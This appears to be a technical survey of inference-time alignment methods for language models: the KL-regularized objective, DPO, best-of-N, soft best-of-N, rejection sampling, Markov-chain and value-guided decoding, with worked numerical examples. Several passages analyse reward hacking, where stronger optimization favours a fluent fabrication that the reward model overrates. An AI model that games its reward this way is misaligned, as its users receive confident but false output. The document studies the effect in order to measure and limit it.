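# Inference-time alignment of language models: decoding methods, fine-tuning and sub-optimality bounds

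## What inference-time alignment is, and the objective it shares with fine-tuning

Inference-time alignment, which some papers call decoding-time or test-time alignment, steers a language model's output as it generates text, without changing the model's weights, the numbers set by training. A typical method draws several candidate responses, or looks at several candidate next words, scores them, and favours those with high scores. The usual alternative is fine-tuning, which trains the model further, changing its weights so that it produces higher-scoring text on its own. In their standard forms, the two approaches share the same mathematical objective, which most of this section explains.

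Fine-tuning is not always practical. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, point out that users can reach many modern models only through a commercial interface, and that others cost too much to fine-tune. An inference-time method also lets its user switch to a new goal by swapping the scorer, though somebody usually still has to train the scorer.

### Generating text and scoring it

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one, appends it and repeats, until it picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response y is therefore a product:

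π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

A model thus defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt, called a policy. Alignment starts from a policy called the reference model, π_ref, which is usually a model already trained on written demonstrations to follow instructions.

Common decoding settings already reshape these probabilities. Temperature sharpens or flattens the next-token distribution, and top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold (Wang, Xu and colleagues, *Beyond Tokens*, 2026). Neither setting carries information about which responses people like, so alignment methods need a reward model to provide it.

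The training data for a reward model are comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose one. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of such choices, assumes that every response has a hidden score r and that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a response that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts a neural network, often a copy of the language model with a last layer that outputs a single number, until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt doesn't change the predictions, so a score of 2 may mean different things for different prompts. The recorded choices are also noisy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*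 (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two influential projects in which pairs of annotators agreed 68% and 72% of the time.

### The objective and its exact solution

Maximizing the expected reward from a reward model goes wrong, as Korbak and colleagues explain, because the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single top-scoring response, even if the reward is perfectly accurate. In practice, researchers have seen this effect as repetitive, less fluent text in translation, dialogue, code generation and other tasks. Korbak and colleagues partly accept that a person who wants a translation wants only the best one, but they note that a full distribution also makes it possible to measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most likely output is often poor.

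*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) mentions a second reason to keep the policy close to the reference model: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. A policy that moves far from the reference model will soon produce text on which the reward scores mean little.

The standard remedy is to charge for distance. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

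KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)],

where E is the average over responses y drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as π favours responses that the reference model would rarely write. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The objective for a prompt x is then

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

again averaging over y drawn from π. The number β is a price, in units of reward per nat.

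This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Putting both terms under one average gives

J(π) = E[r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] = −β · E[log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)))].

The inner denominator looks like a probability distribution except that it does not sum to 1. Call its sum Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), taken over all responses y, and divide by it:

π_tilt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

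Substituting this back turns the objective into

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_tilt).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_tilt. So the tilted distribution π_tilt is the unique best policy, and any other policy falls below the maximum by exactly β times its KL divergence from π_tilt.

A small example makes the formula concrete. Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, and β = 0.25.

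| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward/β) | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.055 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 2.22 | 0.243 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.8 | 3.68 | 0.403 |
| D | 0.05 | 1 | 2.73 | 0.299 |

The fourth column sums to Z ≈ 9.13, and dividing by that sum gives the last column. Expected reward rises from 0.32 under the reference model to 0.74. The KL divergence is about 0.76 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.19 at this β, so the objective rises from 0.32 to 0.55. A policy that always wrote D would get the full reward of 1, but its divergence of log 20 ≈ 3.0 nats would give a penalty of 0.75. Its objective would be 0.25, lower than the reference model's 0.32.

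The tilted distribution also gives C a higher probability than D, although D has the higher reward. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a defect of the objective, because the optimum keeps some of the reference model's biases even when the reward is exactly correct. Here the reference model produces C three times as often as D, and a reward difference of 0.2 outweighs that only when β is below about 0.18. Whether this is a defect depends on how much one trusts the reward, as the end of this section discusses.

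With four responses, Z is a sum of four terms. Computing this sum for real text is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different responses of 100 tokens, and the reward model would have to score each one. Averaging exp(r/β) over a sample from the reference model gives an unbiased estimate of Z, but rare responses with high rewards can dominate the average. In the example, the reference model generates D only 5% of the time, but D contributes 30% of Z at β = 0.25 and about 95% at β = 0.05. Many uses do not need Z. The ratio of the tilted probabilities of two responses to the same prompt does not contain it, and practical methods rely heavily on this.

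### Two routes to the tilted distribution

Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it. In their account, fine-tuning and decoding-time methods correspond to the two classical ways of approximating a distribution that can be written down but not sampled directly. Fine-tuning searches for weights that give a distribution close to the target. Decoding-time methods keep the weights fixed and produce samples that resemble samples from the target.

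Proximal policy optimization (PPO) became the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for the first route. In each round, the model being trained generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. PPO subtracts β·(log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)) from each score to include the KL penalty in the reward, then updates the weights to make choices with better-than-expected results more likely. To limit the size of each update, it takes the ratio of each token's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones and clips it to the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio outside that interval. A learned value function estimates the expected result, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) lists this extra component as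 part of PPO in practice.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, dispenses with both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It starts from the tilted distribution and solves for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π_tilt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the troublesome β log Z(x) cancels. What remains expresses the chance that a person prefers one response in terms of the policy alone. Training can then fit the policy directly to a fixed set of human comparisons, by minimizing the average of

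−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))),

where y_w is the response that the person chose and y_l the one rejected. Each step raises the probability of y_w relative to y_l, and the step is larger when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the name "direct alignment algorithms" for DPO and the methods that grew out of it.

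Either kind of fine-tuning optimizes for the reward once, for all prompts, and produces a model that anyone can sample as usual. It also fixes one reward and one β into the weights. Inference-time methods optimize again for each prompt, and they differ mainly in where they apply the reward.

One family of methods samples several complete responses from the reference model, scores each, and chooses among them. The best known is best-of-N, which returns the highest-scoring of N responses. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) notes that such sampling is fundamentally limited by the reference model's ability to produce good candidates.

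Other methods intervene at every token. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives their common form, in which the probability of each candidate token is proportional to its reference probability times exp(w · score), where w sets the strength of the intervention. This is the tilted formula applied to one token at a time. Reward models are trained on finished responses, but here the score must be computed for a partial one, so many methods use a value function, which estimates the reward the finished response will receive.

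The signal can also come from a second language model. Given a fine-tuned model and its reference model, the DPO relation above turns the ratio of their probabilities into a reward, which can steer a third model that has had no such training. Berdoz and colleagues describe this as emulated fine-tuning. These families are not sharply separated. For instance, *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses a value function to choose among short blocks of text, which is somewhere between choosing tokens and choosing whole responses.

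Prompting, activation steering (shifting a model's internal states as it runs) and post-editing of finished text also leave the weights unchanged. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li et al., 2025) covers them alongside decoding methods.

### When the reward model is wrong

The derivation holds for any reward function. We want responses with a high true reward, meaning high actual quality, but the method cannot observe the true reward, so in practice we use the reward model. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) let the true reward represent human preference, whether a proof passes a checker, or whether a program passes its tests.

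The sub-optimality gap measures how well a method does against a chosen policy, called the comparator. It is the comparator's expected true reward minus the method's, and many papers call it regret. Hsu and colleagues use the best possible policy as the comparator, whereas Huang and colleagues allow any policy with a high true reward, including one that stays closer to the reference model. Because the gap depends on the comparator, gaps from different papers cannot be compared without knowing which comparator each paper uses.

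The four responses show what can happen. Suppose that D is a fluent fabrication. The reward model still gives it 1, but its true reward is 0, and the scores of A, B and C are correct. The best true policy now always writes C and earns 0.8, so take that as the comparator. Lowering β makes the tilted distribution follow the reward model more closely:

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Expected reward-model score | Expected true reward | Sub-optimality gap |
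|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, no tilt | 0 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 0.05 | 2.73 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.76 |

The reward-model score rises with each row of the table. The true reward also rises at first, but then falls well below that of the reference model. A rising reward-model score combined with a falling true reward is called over-optimization, or reward hacking. The table also qualifies the complaint about inherited biases, because the reference model's low probability of writing D was helpful at β = 0.25.

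Every row of the table uses the exact tilted distribution, so none of the loss comes from poor approximation, and spending more computation to reach the same target would not reduce it. A method with a perfect reward model can also lose true reward solely because it uses too few samples to get close to the tilted distribution. Korbak and colleagues distinguish these two failures, a wrong target and a poor approximation to it. A reward-model score alone can show only the poor approximation.

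## Choosing among complete responses: best-of-N and its relatives

Best-of-N draws N responses independently from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward-model score. It doesn't need the reference model's weights or token probabilities. The draws can run in parallel, so a larger N takes more hardware but little extra time. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, put practical values of N between 4 and 128, but say that best-of-N may need 1,000 to 60,000 responses to compete with the best fine-tuned models.

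N controls both the gain in score and the distance from the reference model. The method has no β and no explicit penalty on that distance.

### The output distribution

Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from the reference model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The highest of N scores is no higher than r(x,y) only if all N draws score that low, which happens with probability F(y)^N. By the same reasoning, all N draws score strictly lower than y with probability F⁻(y)^N. If no two different responses have the same score, the difference is the probability that best-of-N returns y:

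π_N(y|x) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives this formula and bases most of its results on it. For the four responses A to D, with reference probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, F is 0.50, 0.80, 0.95 and 1. With N = 4, best-of-N returns A with probability 0.50⁴ ≈ 0.063, B with probability 0.80⁴ − 0.50⁴ ≈ 0.347, C with probability 0.405 and D with probability 0.185. The expected reward-model score rises from 0.32 to 0.68, and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.57 nats.

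For years, papers reported this divergence with a formula that depends only on N:

KL(π_N ‖ π_ref) = log N − (N−1)/N.

The formula is exact when scores vary continuously, without ties. Then u = F(y) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for a draw y from the reference model, and best-of-N picks the draw with the largest u. The largest of N uniform numbers has density N·u^(N−1), so best-of-N multiplies the reference probability of y by this factor. The KL divergence is the average log of this factor under best-of-N, which is log N + (N−1)·E[log u]. Since E[log u] = −1/N for the largest of N uniform numbers, the KL divergence is log N − (N−1)/N.

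Real responses are discrete, and Beirami and colleagues prove that in this case the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. In the four-response example, the formula gives 0.64 nats at N = 4, while the true divergence is 0.57. The formula is too high because four draws often contain the same response twice, and a duplicate adds no new option. The gap can grow without limit as N increases. With two equally likely responses, for example, the formula keeps rising, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

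For long responses, the formula's error is usually small. Beirami and colleagues show that it is at most 2N(N−1) times the probability that two draws from the reference model are identical. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the formula is at most about 0.03 nats too high at N = 128. The bound doesn't guarantee a small error for one-word answers to multiple-choice questions, because two draws are often identical. For these cases, they propose an estimator that also uses the reference probability of the returned response. In the four-response example, it averages 0.61 at N = 4. Based on tens of thousands of random numerical tests, they conjecture that the estimator's average never falls below the true divergence, but they have not proved it.

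If the same reward model acts as judge and there are no ties, best-of-N has a win rate of N/(N+1) against the reference model. The N candidates and the opponent's response are all draws from the reference model, so each of the N + 1 responses is equally likely to have the highest score, and the opponent wins with probability 1/(N+1). Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, too, is an upper bound in the discrete case.

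| N | KL formula (nats) | Exact KL, four responses | Win-rate formula | Exact win rate, four responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 80.0% | 77.6% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.70 | 94.1% | 92.5% |
| 128 | 3.86 | 2.98 | 99.2% | 97.5% |

For large N, the divergence from the reference model is close to log N − 1, so each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many responses. A divergence of 10 nats requires roughly 60,000 responses.

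The win-rate formula does not depend on the quality of the reward model. Even a reward model that assigned random scores would give best-of-128 a 99.2% win rate if the same scores decided the winner. A high win rate judged by the same reward model is therefore not evidence that people would prefer the responses. In the example, if D is again a fluent fabrication with a true reward of 0, the expected true reward falls from 0.50 at N = 4 to 0.34 at N = 16 and almost 0 at N = 128. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports the same pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the reward-model score rises with N while accuracy peaks and then falls. Users therefore cannot choose N from the reward-model score alone.

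### How close best-of-N comes to the tilted distribution

Best-of-N and the tilted distribution both multiply the reference probabilities by a factor that increases with the reward. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) compare them in this form in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. The tilted distribution's factor is exp(r/β), up to a constant. With continuous scores, best-of-N's factor is N·F(y)^(N−1), which depends only on how a response ranks among the reference model's responses. Cubing every reward in the example would therefore change the tilted distribution but not best-of-N.

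The difference between best-of-N and the tilted distribution often hardly matters. In the four-response example, the tilted distribution with β ≈ 0.306 has the same KL divergence from the reference model as best-of-4. Its expected score is 0.689, the highest any policy can reach at that divergence, compared with 0.683 for best-of-4. The KL divergence of best-of-4 from this tilted distribution is only 0.02 nats.

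Best-of-N does worse on some sets of rewards. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three responses that have reference probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 has an expected score of 0.24, whereas the tilted distribution at the same divergence reaches 0.32. Best-of-4 uses only the ranking of the rewards, so it moves a lot of probability to the second response, even though that response is only slightly better than the first. The tilted distribution takes the size of the rewards into account and moves that probability to the third response. In this example, best-of-N gets close to the optimum only once N reaches about 50.

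Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, work out exactly when the two distributions coincide for a single output. The two factors must be proportional, so F^(N−1) must equal exp((r−b)/β) for some constant b. Solving for F gives

F = exp((r − b) / (β(N−1))) for every reward r up to the maximum b.

The distance of a response's reward below the maximum must follow an exponential distribution with mean β(N−1). With such rewards, doubling N−1 has the same effect as halving β. Exact equality requires continuous scores. Balasundaram and Rameshwar also study the discrete case, with d equally likely outputs and rewards of the corresponding logarithmic form, where the divergence between the two distributions shrinks in proportion to 1/d². A trained reward model is not guaranteed to produce scores with this distribution.

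Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, give a more general argument for long responses. They assume that the reference model draws each of m tokens independently from the same distribution, and that the reward is a sum of one score per token. They let N grow as exp(mδ), which gives best-of-N a KL budget of at most δ nats per token, and compare it with the tilted distribution that uses the same budget. As m grows, the KL divergence between the two, divided by m, goes to zero. To prove this, they show that both methods achieve the same reward per token in the limit, then use the fact that any policy within the budget with nearly optimal reward must be close to the tilted distribution.

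Balasundaram and Rameshwar remove the least realistic assumption by proving the same limit for a Markov model, in which each token may depend on a fixed number of earlier ones, with a reward that is a sum of local scores. Such a reward can include a penalty for repeated words, but the usual reward model gives one score to the whole response. The required N is also very large. Allowing a divergence of 0.05 nats per token over 200 tokens requires about 22,000 responses. Because the theorems divide the divergence between the two distributions by the length m, the total divergence may still grow, but more slowly than m.

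In numerical checks, best-of-N came closer to the matching tilted distribution than these conditions suggest. Yang and colleagues generated random reference distributions and rewards over more than 1,000 possible outputs, and the divergence between the two stayed below 0.01 nats for every N up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats. Random rewards are an easy test, though, because they rarely produce the uneven gaps of the three-response example.

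Gui and colleagues avoid relying on reward sizes by aiming for the highest win rate at a given KL divergence. They argue that human comparisons show which response is better, and that any increasing transformation of the reward fits the same comparisons. The optimal policy for this goal multiplies the reference probability by exp(c·F(y)). This is the tilted distribution with the reward replaced by its rank, F(y), and the constant c sets the strength of the tilt. The win rate of best-of-N is within one percentage point of the optimum at every N. The gap is largest at N = 2, where best-of-N wins 66.7% of comparisons and the optimal policy wins about 67.6%. If we trust only the ordering of the reward model's scores, this result justifies best-of-N better than its resemblance to the tilted distribution does.

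Raising N does not bring best-of-N closer to any fixed tilted distribution. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) estimates which β best-of-N corresponds to when rewards are roughly normally distributed. By its formula, if rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the implied β is about 0.62 at N = 16 and 0.41 at N = 128, and it keeps falling towards zero as N grows. In the limit, best-of-N always returns the response with the highest reward-model score, however unlikely that response is under the reference model. Sampling from the tilted distribution at a chosen β therefore requires a different selection method.

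### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N draws the same N candidates but picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). Suppose four draws in the example produce A, A, B and C. Best-of-N returns C. Soft best-of-N with β = 0.25 returns C with probability 0.72, B with probability 0.22 and A with probability 0.06. The method approaches best-of-N as β goes to zero, and ordinary sampling from the reference model as β grows. It converges to the tilted distribution for a fixed β as N grows.

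*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* also bounds the speed of this convergence:

KL(π_tilt ‖ π_soft) ≤ log(1 + V/N),

where V is the variance of exp(r/β) under the reference model, divided by the square of its mean. The error thus falls at least as fast as 1/N, and the paper proves that no faster rate holds in general. V depends heavily on β. In the four-response example V is 2.1 at β = 0.25 and 17 at β = 0.05, so the second setting needs about eight times as many candidates for the same guarantee.

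Soft best-of-N can return only a response it has drawn. When β is small, the tilted distribution puts nearly all its probability on the top response, which is likely to be among the candidates only if N exceeds roughly one over its reference probability. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and nothing else is known about their distribution, the paper's bound guarantees an error below ε nats when β is at least 1/log(1 + 4Nε). With 128 candidates and ε = 0.1, that means a β of about 0.25 or more. Below this threshold the guarantee no longer applies, though the error may still be small for a particular prompt, as it is in the example at β = 0.05.

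As N grows, soft best-of-N gets closer to the distribution tilted by the reward model, including the reward model's errors. Two variants from 2026 address this problem by changing the selection rule. Hsu and colleagues propose Best-of-Tails, which estimates for each prompt how many candidates score near the maximum, then moves between exponential weights, which strongly favour the top scores, and weights that grow only linearly with the reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, analyse best-of-N by win rate instead of expected true reward and propose a simple modification that provably eliminates reward hacking in their setting.

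### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling produces the tilted distribution exactly if the rewards have a known upper bound R_max. It draws a response y from the reference model and accepts it with probability exp((r(x,y) − R_max)/β). If it rejects y, it draws again. The probability of drawing and accepting y is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), so accepted responses follow the tilted distribution, and the sampler never has to compute the normalizing sum Z(x).

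The cost varies. A single draw succeeds with probability Z(x)/exp(R_max/β), so the expected number of draws is exp(R_max/β)/Z(x). When rewards lie between 0 and R_max, Z(x) is at least 1, and the expected number can come close to exp(R_max/β) if high-scoring responses are very rare. The four-response example is much kinder than this worst case:

| β | Soft best-of-16: bound on KL (nats) | Soft best-of-128: bound on KL (nats) | Rejection sampling: expected draws | Rejection sampling: worst case for rewards in [0, 1] |
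|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.016 | 6 | 55 |
| 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 19 | 485 million |

Here the reference model writes the top response, D, 5% of the time, so even a very small β requires at most about 20 draws on average. If the model wrote D only once in a million responses, a small enough β would require about a million draws.

In practice a user has to limit the number of draws. With a limit of 16, the sampler in the example ends without an accepted response about 5% of the time at β = 0.25 and 42% of the time at β = 0.05. This failure probability falls exponentially as the limit N rises, and Hsu and colleagues bound the resulting error by 2·exp(−N·Z(x)/exp(R_max/β)). The bound eventually falls much faster than the 1/N rate of soft best-of-N, but it is of little use until N exceeds the expected number of draws. Soft best-of-N with N candidates loses at most a fraction M/(M+N)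 of the tilted distribution's expected reward, where M is the sampler's expected number of draws minus one. For the example at β = 0.25, this comes to 24% with 16 candidates and 4% with 128.

The ceiling R_max is hard to set in practice because many learned reward models have no natural maximum. Setting it too high by 0.5 leaves the output distribution correct but multiplies the expected number of samples by exp(0.5/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.05. If R_max is too low, the sampler accepts every response with a reward above it with probability 1. Differences in reward among these responses then have no effect, and the sampler returns the best of them less often than the tilted distribution would. Huang and colleagues use rejection sampling with a more conservative target, which limits the damage from errors in the reward model.

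### Markov-chain sampling

The methods so far draw every response from scratch, so they lose a good first half when the second half is bad. Faria and Smith's method, QAlign, instead revises an existing response. It uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution whose normalizing constant is intractable. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) also uses this algorithm, to correct samples from an easily sampled proposal so that they follow the tilted distribution.

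QAlign starts with one response from the reference model and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a position in the current response y uniformly at random.
2. Keep the tokens before that position and let the reference model write a new ending, which gives a proposal y′.
3. Replace y with y′ with probability min(1, exp((r(x,y′) − r(x,y))/β) · |y|/|y′|), where |y| is the number of tokens in y. Otherwise keep y.

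QAlign's acceptance rule contains only rewards and lengths because the reference model's probabilities cancel. Metropolis–Hastings compares the probabilities of y′ and y under the tilted distribution, then corrects for how likely each is to be proposed from the other. The two responses share their opening, so their reference probabilities differ only in their endings. The reference model also generated those endings, so the correction contains the inverse of the same probability ratio, which cancels it. The length ratio remains because any given position is more likely to be chosen in a short response than in a long one. QAlign can therefore run on any model that will continue a given text, even if its provider reveals no probabilities.

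The chain always accepts a higher-scoring ending of equal length. It accepts one that scores 0.2 lower with probability 0.45 at β = 0.25 and 0.02 at β = 0.05. Accepting some lower-scoring endings keeps the chain from only climbing to the highest score. As the number of steps grows, the responses it visits follow the tilted distribution for the chosen β. The method doesn't require an upper bound on the reward.

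Convergence may be slow, however. Successive responses share an opening, and Faria and Smith acknowledge that this limits how fast the chain explores. In a 500-token response, only one step in fifty regenerates anything in the first ten tokens, so a wrong approach chosen in the opening sentence can survive many steps. A small β slows convergence further, since the chain then rejects most proposals once it has found a fairly good response. The steps of one chain must also run sequentially, whereas best-of-N can generate its candidates in parallel. No simple formula gives the number of steps needed for a given prompt.

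Faria and Smith use the whole chain to choose a response, rather than returning the last one. For questions with a definite answer, they return the answer that occurs most often along the chain. For open-ended text, they return the response most similar to all the others, measured by word overlap. If responses with a particular answer have 60% of the probability under the tilted distribution, a single random draw gives that answer 60% of the time, while a vote over a long enough chain almost always gives it.

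Weighted majority voting reaches the same decision from independent samples. It gives each response the weight exp(r/β), adds up the weights of responses with the same final answer, and returns the answer with the largest total. With enough samples, it converges to the most probable answer under the tilted distribution. But it cannot steer later samples towards better text, and it does poorly when the reference model rarely produces high-reward responses.

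### Dropping weak candidates early

Best-of-N generates every response in full, even those that look poor after a few sentences. To see how much of that work is avoidable, Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 responses to one prompt with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored each after 256 tokens and again at the end. The two scores were substantially correlated. Stopping every response whose early score was below the eventual winner's early score would have kept the winner and saved about 85.5% of the tokens. That cutoff is known only in hindsight, so the figure illustrates a possible saving, not a measured one.

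Speculative rejection is a practical method that sets the cutoff by ranking. Short texts take up little memory, so a graphics processor (GPU) can begin far more responses than it could finish. The method starts a very large batch, possibly thousands of responses. When memory is nearly full, it scores all the unfinished texts, stops a fixed fraction α with the lowest scores, and continues with the rest. It repeats this whenever memory fills up again, then returns the completed response with the highest score. On AlpacaFarm, a set of instruction-following prompts, best-of-N needed between 16 and 32 GPUs to match the reward that speculative rejection reached on one, with similar latency.

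Speculative rejection is designed to produce the same result as best-of-N with a very large N, so a larger batch moves its output towards the highest reward-model score and away from any fixed tilted distribution. It shares best-of-N's weakness to an imperfect reward model and reaches large effective values of N with less compute. If there is enough memory to finish the whole batch, it rejects nothing and is identical to best-of-N. Otherwise, it may reject the response that would have scored highest, and starting more responses under the same rule does not remove that risk.

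The risk depends on how well an early score predicts the final one. Sun and colleagues point out that a text may continue unexpectedly. A proof that begins with a long but necessary lemma can look worse halfway through than a confident wrong answer. Ideally, the method would rank partial responses with a value function. According to *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (2026), sampling from the tilted distribution is typically intractable without guidance, but takes time proportional to the length of the text if exact values are available for all partial responses.

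## Steering token by token with a value function

With exact values for partial responses, the adjustment to each next-token probability follows from the definition of the tilted distribution in a few lines.

### The exact next-token rule

Let s stand for the prompt together with the tokens written so far, and (s,z) for the same text with one more token z. Define

W(s) = E[exp(r/β) | s],

where the average runs over the ways in which the reference model would complete s. To find how often a tilted response begins with s, add up the tilted probabilities of all its completions. The sum is π_tilt(s) = π_ref(s)·W(s)/Z(x). The probability that z comes next is π_tilt(s,z)/π_tilt(s), and in this ratio Z(x) cancels:

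π_tilt(z|s) = π_ref(z|s) · W(s,z) / W(s).

The soft value is V_soft(s) = β log W(s). Since W(s) is the same for every candidate z, the rule becomes

π_tilt(z|s) ∝ π_ref(z|s) · exp(V_soft(s,z)/β).

The soft value replaces the reward, and normalizing requires a sum over the vocabulary instead of over all possible responses.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) compares the compute needed for this rule and for rejection sampling on whole responses. For whole responses, compute grows with the largest ratio π_tilt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), whereas for the token-level rule it grows with the largest such ratio for a single token. Suppose that tilting doubles the probability of the right token at each of 100 positions. Whole-response rejection may then need 2^100 draws, but a token-level sampler that knows the exact values needs about two draws per token.

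V_soft(s,z) is hard to compute because it depends on text the model has not generated yet. Before the first token, W equals Z(x), the sum that was already infeasible to compute, and computing W remains infeasible until near the end of the response. Practical methods therefore use a substitute.

### Expected reward and soft value can disagree

The most natural substitute is the expected reward of the completions, but a small example shows the loss this can cause. A response begins with token a or token b, each with probability 0.5 under the reference model. After a, the final reward is always 0.5. After b, the reference model's completions receive a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. Let β = 0.1.

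The expected rewards are 0.5 for a and 0.3 for b. With these values, the next-token rule favours a by exp(0.2/0.1) ≈ 7.4 to 1. In the exact rule, W is e^5 ≈ 148 after a and 0.3·e^10 + 0.7 ≈ 6,609 after b, so the tilted distribution favours b by about 45 to 1. The soft values are 0.5 for a and 0.88 for b.

Token a is the better start if the reference model finishes the response unaided, but b is much better if the sampler keeps steering, because steering can avoid b's bad completions. When both samplers also steer the later tokens, each gets a reward of almost 1 if it starts with b. But the expected-value sampler seldom starts with b, so its expected reward is about 0.56, compared with 0.99 for the exact rule. After subtracting the KL penalty, the objective is 0.51 for the expected-value sampler, 0.81 for the exact rule and 0.40 for the reference model.

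The soft value is also the maximum, over all ways of completing the text, of the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For b, this is a nearly certain reward of 1 minus a KL penalty of about 0.12 for avoiding the 70% of completions that fail.

The effect of this substitution depends on β. In this example, both rules favor *a* once β exceeds about 0.59. For large β, the soft value is close to the expected reward plus its variance divided by 2β. Expected reward is therefore a reasonable substitute when steering is gentle (large β) or when all completions of a given text have similar rewards.

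### Applying the reward model to unfinished text

The cheapest substitute needs no new training. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, take an ordinary reward model and apply it to the text so far. At each step their method, alignment as reward-guided search, takes the k tokens that the language model ranks highest, appends each in turn, and computes

score(z) = LM(z|s) + w · r(s,z),

where LM(z|s) is the language model's own score for the token and w is a weight. The greedy version takes the token with the highest score. A stochastic version samples among the k candidates with probabilities proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ is a temperature. If LM is a log-probability and τ = 1, this is the exact rule restricted to k tokens, with w = 1/β and the reward of the unfinished text in place of V_soft.

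That last replacement is the weak point, because Khanov and colleagues trained their reward model only on finished responses. In their experiments, the average reward rose with w up to a point and then fell, even though the same reward model steered the decoding and scored the final text. They suggest that a large w favours short-term reward over the text as a whole.

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) also describes the token-level signal from this method as noisy. In its comparison on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, the method improved the score on harmful prompts but reduced the score on general instructions to well below the unsteered model's.

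### Training a scorer for prefixes

A scorer can instead learn to predict how a partial text will turn out. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, did this for yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a translation is formal. They want text from the reference model conditional on the finished text having attribute A. By Bayes' rule,

P(z | s, A) ∝ P(A | s,z) · π_ref(z|s).

The first factor comes from a classifier that reads a prefix and predicts whether the completed text will have the attribute. Every prefix of a training text serves as an example, labeled with the full text's label. Because the classifier predicts how the text will turn out, the sampler can choose words that make room for later ones. In one poetry example, a line must end on its tenth syllable with a rhyme for "fear". After seven syllables, "clear" would come too early, so the sampler picks "pretty" first and then "clear".

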